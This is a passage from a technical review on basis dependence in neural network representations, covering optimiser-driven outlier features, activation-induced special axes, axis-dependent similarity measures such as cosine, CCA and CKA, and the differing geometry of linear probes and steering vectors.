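Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer Language Model Residual Stream*, ran the missing comparison between Adam and SGD with momentum, using a model with 12 million weights trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with SGD. They trained with SGD for about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so the difference in kurtosis isn't due to one model being worse than the other.

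In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found a kurtosis of about 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, which both scale each weight's step separately, and 3 with SGD. The SGD model predicted text worst, which weakens that comparison. Stronger evidence comes from their tests of OrthoAdam, an optimiser that rotates the gradients with fixed matrices before computing Adam's averages. Together with a change to the attention softmax, it lowered kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 with no loss of performance. Storing the weights in 4 bits then raised perplexity by 0.3, compared with 3,565 before the changes.

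One result seems to contradict this. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 125-million-weight GPT-2 significantly worse after a rotation of its weights. However, that rotation shuffled and mixed all the network's weights together, whereas Elhage and colleagues rotated only the stream. Adam may well benefit from how a network's weights divide into matrices and units, even if the stream has no outlier dimensions.

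*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) presents the main objection to blaming Adam alone. The researchers kept AdamW, a common variant of Adam, but removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable. Kurtosis, their measure of outlier features, fell sharply and stayed at or below about 20, while perplexity at 1.2 billion weights was 13.9 with or without normalisation. They describe the reduction in kurtosis as up to four orders of magnitude. It can't be that large in their smaller models, because their measure ranges from 1 to the number of dimensions, which is 768 in those models.

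Normalisation can't explain the position of the outliers, however. He and colleagues got the highest kurtosis with a normalisation that has no trainable weights and treats every direction alike. An identity that they use, written out in full in *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026), suggests how architecture and optimiser could both contribute. Let X hold the states of n inputs as rows, with d coordinates each, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

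n²d × kurtosis + Σ(squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX) = Σ(squared entries of XXᵀ).

Kurtosis here means the version defined by He and colleagues, which first averages each coordinate's square over the inputs. The right side depends only on how similar the inputs' states are to one another, so rotation doesn't change it. The choice of axes determines how that total is split between the two terms on the left.

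For example, suppose two inputs both have the state (√2, 0). The right side is 16. The off-diagonal entries of XᵀX are zero, so the kurtosis term must equal 16, and the kurtosis is 2, the maximum for two coordinates. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, both states are (1, −1). The off-diagonal term is now 8, and the kurtosis is 1, the minimum.

On this account, an architecture that makes the states for different inputs more alike raises the total, and Adam pushes more of it into the kurtosis term. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature* argues that SOAP, an optimiser that works in rotated axes, keeps kurtosis low by moving the total into the correlations between coordinates. The paper's evidence comes from image compression, but He and colleagues also found that SOAP reduces outliers in language models. In a model of 125 million weights that combined SOAP with their normalisation-free design, rounding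 weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 14.71 to 14.87. With the standard design and Adam, the same rounding raised it from 16.00 to 63.4.

Changing the optimiser during fine-tuning has a weaker effect. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares fine-tuning with Adam to fine-tuning with Muon, which processes each weight matrix as a whole. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher on two and about equal on two. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the pattern forms during the original training, though the comparison doesn't test this directly.

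### Can later layers undo a rotation?

A hidden layer with an elementwise activation function differs from the stream because rotating the function's inputs changes what the layer computes. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether training can compensate for such a rotation. They took a convolutional network that classified 92% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and applied a random rotation just before the first layer's activation function. They froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then repeated this for each later layer in turn.

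Retraining could not undo the rotations. They raised the error about as much as giving the frozen layers random weights did, and the error was worse for deeper layers. Rotating a single layer also raised the error significantly.

This result depends on freezing the layer's own weights, because if they could still change, they could cancel the rotation before it reached the activation function. The experiment shows that the learned weights suit the axes on which the function acts, but not that good performance requires one particular assignment of features to those axes.

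Brown and colleagues found evidence against a single such assignment. They matched neurons between separately trained networks as well as possible and measured how strongly the matched neurons varied together. This agreement hardly changed when they made the networks up to 32 times as wide. Except at the narrowest widths, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones. Giving two networks the same two frozen early blocks was enough to raise their agreement considerably.

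*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of convolutional networks do align at above-chance levels, even across architectures and datasets. It compares the stored axes with gradually rotated ones, while Brown and colleagues compare trained networks with untrained ones. The two findings are compatible because networks can tend to use certain axes and still be far from using the same set.

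### Moving the special axes with another activation function

If the activation function makes the stored axes special, a function that acts along other directions should make those special instead. Bird tested this in small autoencoders trained on images. In one example, the compressed state had 24 coordinates, and the activation function applied tanh along 48 directions, most of which did not lie along the stored axes.

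To see where the states gathered, Bird took two of the chosen directions at a time and turned a "spotlight" through the plane that they span. For each angle θ, the method records

f(θ) = share of states whose cosine with the spotlight's direction is at least 0.9.

A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. The state (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.949 with the direction (1, 0), so a spotlight pointing that way includes it. Its cosine with (1, 1) is 0.894, so a spotlight at 45 degrees just misses it. If states gather around the chosen directions, f(θ) rises each time the spotlight passes one, but it stays flat if the states spread evenly.

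Before training, f(θ) was very low at all angles. After training, it rose and fell in step with the chosen directions, and in some planes the peaks included about 90% of the data. The states showed no alignment with the stored axes. Bird had removed other likely causes by training with momentum gradient descent instead of Adam, drawing the starting weights from a Gaussian, and using no normalisation or weight penalties. The layer had no activation function before it, so the activation function could not have moved the states into place directly, and training must have shaped the encoder's weights to put them there.

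This is good causal evidence that activation functions create special axes, at least in small image autoencoders. In larger networks, Bird expects the optimiser, the normalisation and the output layer to create their own special directions, and nobody knows which usually has the strongest effect.

### A fixed rotation between layers

In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) studies directions that the unembedding matrix makes special. The models are 12-layer transformers with 125 million weights and 768-dimensional states. The unembedding matrix is tied to (the same as) the embedding table. Oskin once calls it frozen, but the description of the set-up mentions only the tying.

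In ordinary trained models, most of what the attention layers write lies nearly at right angles to the directions that the unembedding reads to make the final prediction. Oskin tested whether this matters by turning the attention heads' values 10 degrees towards those directions. The loss rose 64 times as much as after a random rotation of the same size. When each position kept its own value instead of averaging over others, the ratio fell to 1.05. Oskin concludes that the separation keeps attention's averaging from blurring the prediction. The directions that the unembedding reads therefore have a function, and they are not stored axes.

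Oskin then inserted a fixed rotation halfway through the network and trained the network with it in place. A penalty during training kept the early states at right angles to the prediction and pushed the later ones towards it. If the unembedding had its own weights, it could rotate with the later layers and cancel the inserted rotation. A tied unembedding can't simply do that, because the same table also provides the input to the first layers.

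| Training | Usable models | Correct final words on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 of 9 | 26.6% |
| Penalty and a dense random rotation | 7 of 8 | 25.7% |
| Penalty and a sparse rotation that turns coordinates in pairs | 9 of 9 | 26.0% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The percentages cover only the usable models. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, no rotation stood out. In a further experiment, Oskin chose a set of axes at random and penalised correlations between the states' coordinates along them. Seven of eight models trained successfully and adopted the chosen axes in their early layers, where the sum of the squared correlations was 3 to 28 times lower than along comparison axes. Perplexity rose only from 19.1 to 19.5.

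A model could easily have satisfied a simpler penalty without adopting the axes, by making one direction so large that it dominated the measurement. Oskin checked for this by removing the five strongest directions, and the chosen axes still stood out by a factor of four. The same check is useful for any claim that a whole basis is special, since a few outlier dimensions alone can produce that result.

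The comparison of success rates is weaker evidence. Ordinary training failed in four of nine runs, which is a lot for a model of this size, so the rotation may be compensating for an unstable training setup. All the models share the same design and scale.

### From a special axis to a meaningful one

Oskin drew axes at random rather than choosing them for what they represent, and they became special because a penalty rewarded them. Outlier dimensions may also be special for reasons unrelated to meaning. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are large whatever the text, and they suspect that these coordinates are artefacts of the optimiser that represent no meaningful feature. A constant value can't distinguish one input from another, but smaller variations around it could. *S2D* (2026) treats the dominant directions as meaningful and only their extreme size as an artefact. Caples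 and Neuhaus mention early, unpublished signs that learned features align with the outlier coordinates.

A model can also learn to use an arbitrary direction. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, added random, untrained biases to the queries and values of attention heads, whose axes are otherwise free to rotate. A query bias b multiplies the attention weight of a token with key k by e^(k·b), before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. This factor is about 7.4 when k·b is 2 and about 0.14 when k·b is −2. The models learned to align the keys of certain classes of tokens with the average bias, so that particular heads amplified those tokens. Since the direction was random, the evidence that it means something comes from which tokens' keys align with it.

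An interpreter therefore needs labelled examples to show that an axis has a meaning. Bird makes this point about the spotlight method, where alignment over a whole dataset suggests, but doesn't establish, that neurons stand for concepts. The axis should separate new examples of the proposed concept from near misses across its whole range of values, not just at the top. Changing the state along the axis should also change the model's behaviour in the way the proposed meaning implies.

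The search for a matching label needs its own control. With 768 axes and 1,000 candidate labels, there are 768,000 possible matches, and some will look impressive by chance. Running the same search on randomly rotated axes shows how many such matches to expect.

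## Choosing measures of similarity that do not depend on the axes

Researchers usually measure how similarly a model represents two inputs or two words by comparing the directions of their vectors. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

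The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. The matrix D = diag(2, 1) turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is

(2 × 2 − 1 × 1)/(√5 × √5) = 3/5 = 0.6.

The output stays the same if we multiply the next matrix by the inverse of D. With D = diag(10, 1), the cosine would be 0.98. A suitable invertible matrix can give any two independent vectors any cosine strictly between −1 and 1. Only rotations and uniform changes of scale preserve all cosines.

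Whether a cosine is arbitrary therefore depends on the layer. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, the symmetries are rotations, which preserve cosines between states. The keys of an attention head can be transformed in more ways without changing what the model computes, and some of these transformations change cosines. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) discusses KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosines. KeyDiff could delete different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function. Rotary position encoding doesn't prevent this, because each pair of coordinates can still be rescaled separately. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they do dispute that these cosines can explain why.

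Cosines also depend on the origin. Adding (10, 10) to the unembedding vector of every token leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. But it turns (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (11, 10) and (10, 11), which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.995. Subtracting the average token vector from every token's vector before computing cosines removes this dependence.

### What a recommender's training objective fixes

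Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied recommender systems simple enough to solve exactly. A table X has a row for each user and a column for each item, and its entries record what each user consumed. Matrix factorisation approximates X by XABᵀ. The rows of XA are user vectors, the rows of B are item vectors, and the predicted score for a user and an item is the dot product of their vectors. Steck and colleagues compare two training objectives:

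1. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²
2. ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large numbers.

The first objective contains A and B only in the product ABᵀ. Replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, where D is any diagonal matrix with nonzero diagonal entries, rescales each coordinate separately but leaves the product, and so the objective, unchanged. For example, a user vector (4, 1) gives the items (1, 1) and (1, −1) scores of 5 and 3. If we halve the user's first coordinate and double the items' first coordinates, the user becomes (2, 1) and the items become (2, 1) and (2, −1). The scores are still 5 and 3 because the halving and doubling cancel. But the dot product between the two items goes from 0 to 3, because both of their first coordinates are doubled, and their cosine goes from 0 to 0.6. The cosine between the user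 and the first item also changes, from 0.86 to 1, because the vectors' lengths change.

The second objective penalises the user and item vectors separately. In the example, the user's squared first coordinate is 16, and the items' squared first coordinates sum to 2. Multiplying the items' first coordinate by c and dividing the user's by c gives a penalty proportional to 16/c² + 2c², which is smallest at c ≈ 1.68. The penalty therefore fixes the scale of each coordinate. Rotations are still allowed because they preserve sums of squares, but they don't affect cosines.

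A unique cosine isn't necessarily a good measure of similarity, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether this one is. The first objective also has an advantage over the second, because it is equivalent to randomly deleting inputs during training, which often improves predictions on new data.

When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of the rescaling D makes the cosine between any two different items zero. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, using vectors of 50 numbers. Three rescalings of the same solution gave very different patterns of item similarity, though they compared the patterns only by eye. One remedy they suggest is to compare users by the cosines between their rows of XABᵀ, where D cancels.

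### Does normalised training remove the freedom?

Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from the training objective. Many embedding models, including CLIP, which matches images with captions, scale their vectors to length 1 before computing the loss. For such vectors, 1 minus the cosine is half the squared distance, so cosine and distance rank neighbours identically. Bouhsine argues that D can no longer be chosen freely, because stretching the axes would change the vectors' lengths. He accepts Steck and colleagues' result for models trained on plain dot products, and concedes that normalising those models' vectors after training doesn't help, since the stretch has already changed their directions.

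The proof has a gap. If we multiply coordinate i by sᵢ, an item vector b of length 1 keeps its length when

Σ (sᵢ² − 1)bᵢ² = 0.

Positive and negative terms can cancel, so bᵢ can be nonzero where sᵢ differs from 1, contrary to Bouhsine's conclusion. Take the items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and multiply the first coordinate by √1.6 and the second by √0.4. Both items still have length 1, because (1.6 + 0.4)/2 = 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6. Adding a third item at (1, 0) rules out this rescaling, because that item's length would become 1.26.

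The argument therefore works only with enough different items. Ruling out every invertible matrix other than rotations takes at least d(d + 1)/2 items in d dimensions, which is 3 for d = 2 and 295,296 for d = 768. A sentence encoder can exceed that number because it accepts any sentence. A table of 50,000 products with 768-number vectors has too few items, so some matrices other than rotations remain possible unless training also constrains the user vectors.

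Normalisation also protects only the vectors that the loss normalises. SimCLR, another of Bouhsine's examples, normalises the output of a small extra network that developers usually remove after training, so the argument doesn't cover the layer they keep.

### Word-similarity scores

Word embeddings give each word one vector, regardless of context. The popular methods word2vec and GloVe fit the dot products between these word vectors and a second set of context vectors to statistics about which words occur together. Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019), in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*, point out that multiplying the word vectors by any invertible matrix leaves these dot products unchanged if the context vectors are adjusted to compensate. Yet researchers often judge embeddings by the cosines between word vectors. With 300-dimensional vectors, there are 45,149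 independent ways to change those cosines without changing the training objective.

Carrington and colleagues measured the effect on two tests that compare cosines with human ratings of word pairs. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the cosines and the ratings put the pairs in the same order.

| Word vectors | WordSim-353, GloVe | WordSim-353, word2vec | SimLex-999, GloVe | SimLex-999, word2vec |
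|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.601 | 0.700 | 0.371 | 0.441 |
| With VVᵀ = I | 0.641 | 0.645 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| Coordinates rescaled to maximise the score | 0.679 | 0.797 | 0.560 | 0.583 |

The columns of V are the word vectors, and the condition VVᵀ = I means that their squared components along any direction sum to 1. For the last row, Carrington and colleagues tuned 300 scales on the test pairs, so its score is not a fair measure of quality. They include it only to show how much the score can change.

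The middle row matters more for comparing the two methods. On WordSim-353, word2vec's lead shrinks from 0.099 to 0.004 when both sets of vectors satisfy the condition, so most of that lead may come from the scale of the coordinates. On SimLex-999, the lead is about 0.07 with either version of the vectors.

Carrington and colleagues also multiplied the GloVe vectors by 1,000 random matrices and found that the original vectors scored towards the top of the resulting range. This suggests that training doesn't pick at random from the permitted solutions. However, some of the random matrices nearly erased whole coordinates, which probably lowered the scores of the altered copies.

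*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues, 2025) draws many plausible embeddings to estimate uncertainty. The same freedom makes the average of all plausible embeddings zero, because reversing the sign of every vector leaves the probability unchanged. The paper avoids this by fixing as many context vectors as there are dimensions. This makes the coordinates unique, but different fixed values would give different cosines. To compare two embeddings, the paper instead uses the differences between the co-occurrence probabilities they predict, which are the same on any axes.

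### How many neighbours change in a trained network

Cain changed the axes in the digit classifier from the first section in a way that left every prediction the same. The cosine between two hidden states changed by 0.1328 on average. Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change. The Jaccard overlap between the two lists, which is the number of images on both divided by the number on at least one, averaged 0.7209.

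Cain interprets this as about 28% of neighbours changing, which is too high. Two lists of ten that share s images contain 20 − s distinct images between them, so their overlap is s/(20 − s). Setting this equal to 0.7209 gives s ≈ 8.4, so about 16% of the neighbours were replaced. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average cosine change was 0.0501 and the overlap was 0.7228, which again means about 8.4 shared neighbours.

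For the CIFAR-10 network, Cain then varied the condition number of D, which is its largest stretch divided by its smallest. At a condition number of 1, cosines stayed the same. At 20, they changed by about 0.08 on average, the overlap fell to about 0.63 (7.7 shared neighbours), and the nearest neighbour changed for 37% of images.

Both models were small, and the CIFAR-10 network classified only 68% of test images correctly. More importantly, Cain inserted D by hand between the hidden layer and the classifier. If the hidden layer ends in a ReLU, most such matrices only re-describe its output in coordinates that no training run of the original architecture could produce. The experiment shows how sensitive cosines are to a stretch, but not how much they differ between real training runs.

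*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) presents evidence that training makes some of the geometry of representations reproducible. CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds had similar large principal components, and therefore similar distances between images. Kornblith and colleagues explain that a network trained by gradient descent learns faster along directions in which its inputs vary more, so stretching the axes changes what it learns but rotating them doesn't.

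Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, and add that any broader claim requires showing that the geometry is stable across seeds and training runs. Ordinary cosines may well be stable in this way, but this has to be tested.

### Whitening

Whitening multiplies each state by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states over some dataset. Afterwards, every direction has a variance of 1. Suppose D = diag(2, 1) has turned the four data points ±(1, 1) and ±(1, −1) into ±(2, 1) and ±(2, −1). The first coordinate then has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. Whitening halves the first coordinate, which brings the cosine between (2, 1) and (2, −1) from 0.6 back to its original value of 0.

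The dot product of two whitened states is uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where u and v are the states before whitening and Σ is the covariance matrix. Under any invertible change of coordinates D, it becomes (Du)ᵀ(DΣDᵀ)⁻¹(Dv), which equals uᵀΣ⁻¹v because D cancels.

The drawback of whitening is that it adopts the convention that all directions count equally. In Cain's digit classifier, the variances ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening increased the weakest direction's variance about 2,400 times relative to the strongest's. If the weak directions are mostly noise, the whitened cosines will be noisy too. These cosines also depend on the dataset, because news articles and computer code will produce states with different covariances.

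Whitening also requires more examples than dimensions, preferably many more. With 1,000 prompts and states of 4,096 numbers, Σ has no inverse. If we centre the states and whiten only the directions in which they vary, every pair of prompts will have a cosine of −1/999 in almost any model. Nearly equal similarities for all pairs therefore suggest too little data.

### Canonical correlation and centred kernel alignment

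Two networks' states for the same inputs lie in different spaces, so a cosine between them means little. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one direction in each space such that the coordinates along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs of directions in the same way, requiring their coordinates to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Researchers often summarise the pairs by their mean squared correlation. Applying an invertible linear map to either space doesn't change the result, because any weighted sum of the old coordinates can also be written as a weighted sum of the new ones.

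This invariance becomes a weakness when the states have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, because a linear map can then almost always fit one network's states to the other's perfectly. Kornblith and colleagues prove that if each network's states are linearly independent, no measure invariant to such maps can distinguish the two networks.

To reduce noise, a variant called SVCCA drops the directions with little variance before applying CCA. Stretching the axes can change which directions are dropped, so SVCCA, unlike CCA, is not invariant to every invertible map.

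Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues recommend, compares the dot products between all pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other. Its linear version, for centred X and Y, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

Rotations and uniform scaling don't change CKA, but stretching some directions more than others does. For the four points above and their stretched copies, CKA is 80/93.3 ≈ 0.86, while every canonical correlation is 1. Cain describes both methods as approximately independent of the axes, which overstates CKA's independence.

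Kornblith and colleagues defend this dependence with a test on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, SVCCA 15.1%, and CCA 10.6%. CCA's result is about what guessing would achieve in a ten-layer network. In transformers, every measure did better than guessing and CCA was among the best, so the case against CCA is much weaker for transformers.

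CKA can also mislead because it gives more weight to high-variance directions. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 100, and each has another 100 directions with variance 1 that are unrelated to the other network's. Their CKA is 10,000/10,100 ≈ 0.99, while their mean squared canonical correlation is 1/101 ≈ 0.01. The outlier dimensions of transformers could produce such a result, so CKA should be computed with and without the highest-variance directions.

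### The causal inner product

At the last hidden layer, a language model multiplies the state λ by each token's unembedding vector γ. The two kinds of vector change in opposite ways when the axes change, so a cosine between a state and a token vector isn't fixed. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed the causal inner product in 2023 to give them a common geometry. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the new vectors as

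g = A(γ − γ₀) and ℓ = (A⁻¹)ᵀλ,

where γ₀ is a constant vector. The model's probabilities are the same for every invertible A, so they can't determine which A to use. Park and colleagues therefore add a requirement about meaning. Concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, should be at right angles. In practice, they choose A by whitening the token vectors over the vocabulary. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, credits the method with placing probes, which read a property from a state, and steering vectors, which change the state, in one geometry.

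The section on identifiability described two equivalent models of "red", "blue" and "green". The directions from "green" to "red" and from "green" to "blue" are 90 degrees apart in one model and 45 degrees apart in the other, but whitening makes them 60 degrees apart in both. This angle does not depend on the colours, because whitening turns any three tokens that span a plane into the corners of an equilateral triangle. Real vocabularies have many more tokens than dimensions, so their whitened angles can carry information.

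Yao and colleagues cite an objection by Golechha and colleagues that directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly at right angles anyway, and that whitening can itself produce right angles. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016 in absolute value. A cosine near zero between the directions for language and gender is therefore weak evidence that the geometry reflects meaning. The evidence would be stronger if related concepts had clearly larger cosines and shuffled word pairs didn't reproduce the pattern.

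### What justifies each measure

| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | What it assumes or discards | When its use is justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine on the stored axes | Rotation, uniform scaling | Assumes that the relative scale of directions is meaningful | The layer's symmetries are only rotations and uniform scaling, or the cosines are stable across seeds |
| Cosine after whitening | Any invertible linear map | Gives all directions equal variance on one dataset | There are many examples, and weak directions matter |
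| CCA | Any invertible linear map | Discards the variance of each direction | The question is whether a linear map relates two sets of states |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling | Gives high-variance directions more weight | Variance is reproducible, and no few directions dominate |
| Causal inner product | Any invertible linear map, with token vectors and states changing together | Gives all directions equal variance over the vocabulary | The concepts correspond to tokens, and the states come from the last layer |
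| Dot products between user and item, query and key, or state and token | Any invertible linear map, with the other set compensating | Compares vectors only across the two sets | The model itself uses these products |

The dot products in the last row are the only entries that need neither a chosen dataset nor an assumption about scale. We can also use them to compare two items indirectly, by checking whether the same users give both items similar scores. But the result then depends on which users we include and how much weight we give each one. Similarly, we can compare two hidden states by the log-ratios of the probabilities they give to various tokens, and the result depends on which tokens we include and how we weight them. For example, an interpreter who cares about medical questions can justify giving more weight to the names of diseases than to punctuation.

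## Reading or changing one coordinate with a single direction

A similarity measure compares whole states, but researchers often want to study one property, such as whether a review is positive. A linear probe reads the property from a state h by computing w·h + b, where researchers fit the vector w and the number b to labelled examples. To change the property, they choose a steering vector v, replace h with h + αv, where the number α scales the change, and let the later layers run as usual.

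Both w and v are lists of d numbers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) points out that steering methods often reuse a probe's direction. This is risky because the two vectors change differently when the axes change, and the direction that best reveals a property may not be the one that best alters it.

### How each vector changes with the axes

Suppose h becomes Dh. The probe keeps its score if w becomes (D⁻¹)ᵀw, since

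((D⁻¹)ᵀw)·(Dh) = wᵀD⁻¹Dh = w·h.

A steering vector is a difference between two states, so it transforms the same way they do. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) show in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that if D maps each state h to Dh, the steering vector v must become Dv, because D(h + αv) = Dh + αDv.

With D = diag(2, 1) and w = v = (1, 1), the new probe is (0.5, 1) and the new steering vector is (2, 1). Their cosine falls from 1 to 2/(1.118 × 2.236) = 0.8, but their dot product is still 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2. The dot product doesn't depend on the axes because it is the amount by which adding v raises the probe's score. The cosine depends heavily on the axes, since a suitable D can make the two vectors parallel or almost perpendicular whenever their dot product is positive.

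This makes "steer along the probe" an ambiguous instruction. The two copies compute the same function and the two probes give the same scores, but steering along the probe means adding (1, 1) in the original axes and (0.5, 1) in the stretched copy. Adding (0.5, 1) in the stretched copy is equivalent to adding (0.25, 1) in the original.

When D is a rotation, (D⁻¹)ᵀ equals D, so the vector that reads a coordinate and the vector that changes it rotate together. Their cosine is therefore well defined in the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, though the two vectors can still point in very different directions.

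### Representing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each feature i a representation vector aᵢ and a probe vector bᵢ. The state contains aᵢ multiplied by the feature's strength, and bᵢ recovers that strength. Exact recovery requires bᵢ·aᵢ = 1 for each feature i and bᵢ·aⱼ = 0 for every other feature j. The vectors aᵢ and bᵢ need not be parallel.

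Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (1, 1). The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover both features exactly. A state with 3 units of "cat" and 2 of "happy" is (5, 2), and the probes give 5 − 2 = 3 and 2. Adding the representation vector of "cat" to this state gives (6, 2), which raises "cat" to 4 and leaves "happy" at 2. Adding the "cat" probe instead gives (6, 1), which raises "cat" to 5 but lowers "happy" to 1.

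Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's two vectors can be almost orthogonal. Their construction starts from nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1: one vector cᵢ per feature and two more, a\* and b\*. It then sets

aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*.

If the starting vectors are exactly orthogonal, bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is 0, so each probe reads only its own feature. But aᵢ and bᵢ both have length √(1 + λ²), so the cosine between them is only 1/(1 + λ²). When λ = 3, this cosine is 0.1, which is an angle of 84 degrees, while the representation vectors of any two features have a cosine of 0.9. If the starting vectors are only nearly orthogonal, the space can hold more features than it has dimensions, and the reading errors stay small as long as few features are active at once.

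Limiting the lengths of the vectors rules this out. If no vector is longer than γ and no reading is off by more than ε, then the cosine between aᵢ and bᵢ is at least (1 − ε)/γ². In the example, γ² is 10 and the errors are zero, so the bound is 0.1, which is exactly the cosine in the construction. When γ is 1, the two vectors must nearly coincide. Weight penalties in training discourage long vectors, so extreme cases may be rare in real models, but the theorem doesn't establish how closely the two vectors align in those models.

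Garg and colleagues see the same pair of vectors in sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to detect features and another to rebuild the state from those features.

### Cancelling noise

Correlated noise can also make the best linear probe differ from the direction in which a property moves the state. Suppose a property raises the first coordinate by 1 and leaves the second alone, and both coordinates have noise with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first removes most of the shared noise and lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.19. The best linear probe is therefore (1, −0.9), which gives a large weight to a coordinate the property doesn't change and is about 42 degrees from the direction of change, (1, 0).

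*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the best reading direction a filter and the direction of change a pattern. The usual estimate of the pattern is the mean difference Δμ, the average state of examples with the property minus the average state of those without it. A standard formula for the filter is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within each class. Multiplying a filter by the covariance turns it back into a pattern. In the example, this gives (0.19, 0), which points along (1, 0) again. The multiplication also converts a vector that transforms like a probe under a change of coordinates into one that transforms like a steering vector. The causal inner product makes a similar conversion at the last layer.

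A probe's weights and its pattern can point in quite different directions in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines 150 probes that separate "recovering" states from "failed" ones. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the mean difference pointed in almost the same direction, with a median cosine of 0.99.

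### What leaves a probe undetermined

Even with the axes fixed, many different probes often fit the labelled examples. One cause is correlation between properties, as with the cows and the grass in the section on identifiability. If two properties always occur together in the training set, a probe can fit the examples by reading either property or any mixture of the two, and only examples that have one property without the other can distinguish these probes.

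Another cause is directions in which the training states don't vary. If u·h is the same for every example, then w + cu gives the same scores as w after we adjust b to cancel the constant. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 dimensions, there are at least 3,097 independent such directions. For large c, the probe points almost entirely along u, although u carries no information about the property in these examples.

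Regularisation chooses among such probes by penalising large weights. Ridge regression, the most common form, adds λ‖w‖² to the squared error. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, write the resulting weight along each principal component as

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0, and it magnifies noise in quiet directions. Take 8,000 examples of a property with variance 1. A direction with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.5. An unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 will have a covariance of about 0.00011 by chance. Dividing that by its variance, 0.0001, gives a weight of about 1.1, so the useless direction gets more than twice the weight of the useful one. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.011.

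The ridge penalty depends on how the axes are scaled, because stretching a low-variance direction turns it into a high-variance one. Only rotations leave the ridge solution unchanged. A ridge probe therefore assumes that the relative scale of directions is meaningful.

Emneby and colleagues tested the effect on birth years in Llama-2-7B. They took pairs of people born in the twentieth century and replaced the first person's coordinate along a direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction for the birth year, the decade it predicts for the first person should change to the second person's. For comparison, they trained one direction on the results of such interventions.

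| Direction | Error in reading the year (share of variance) | Error after the intervention (squared decades) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 |

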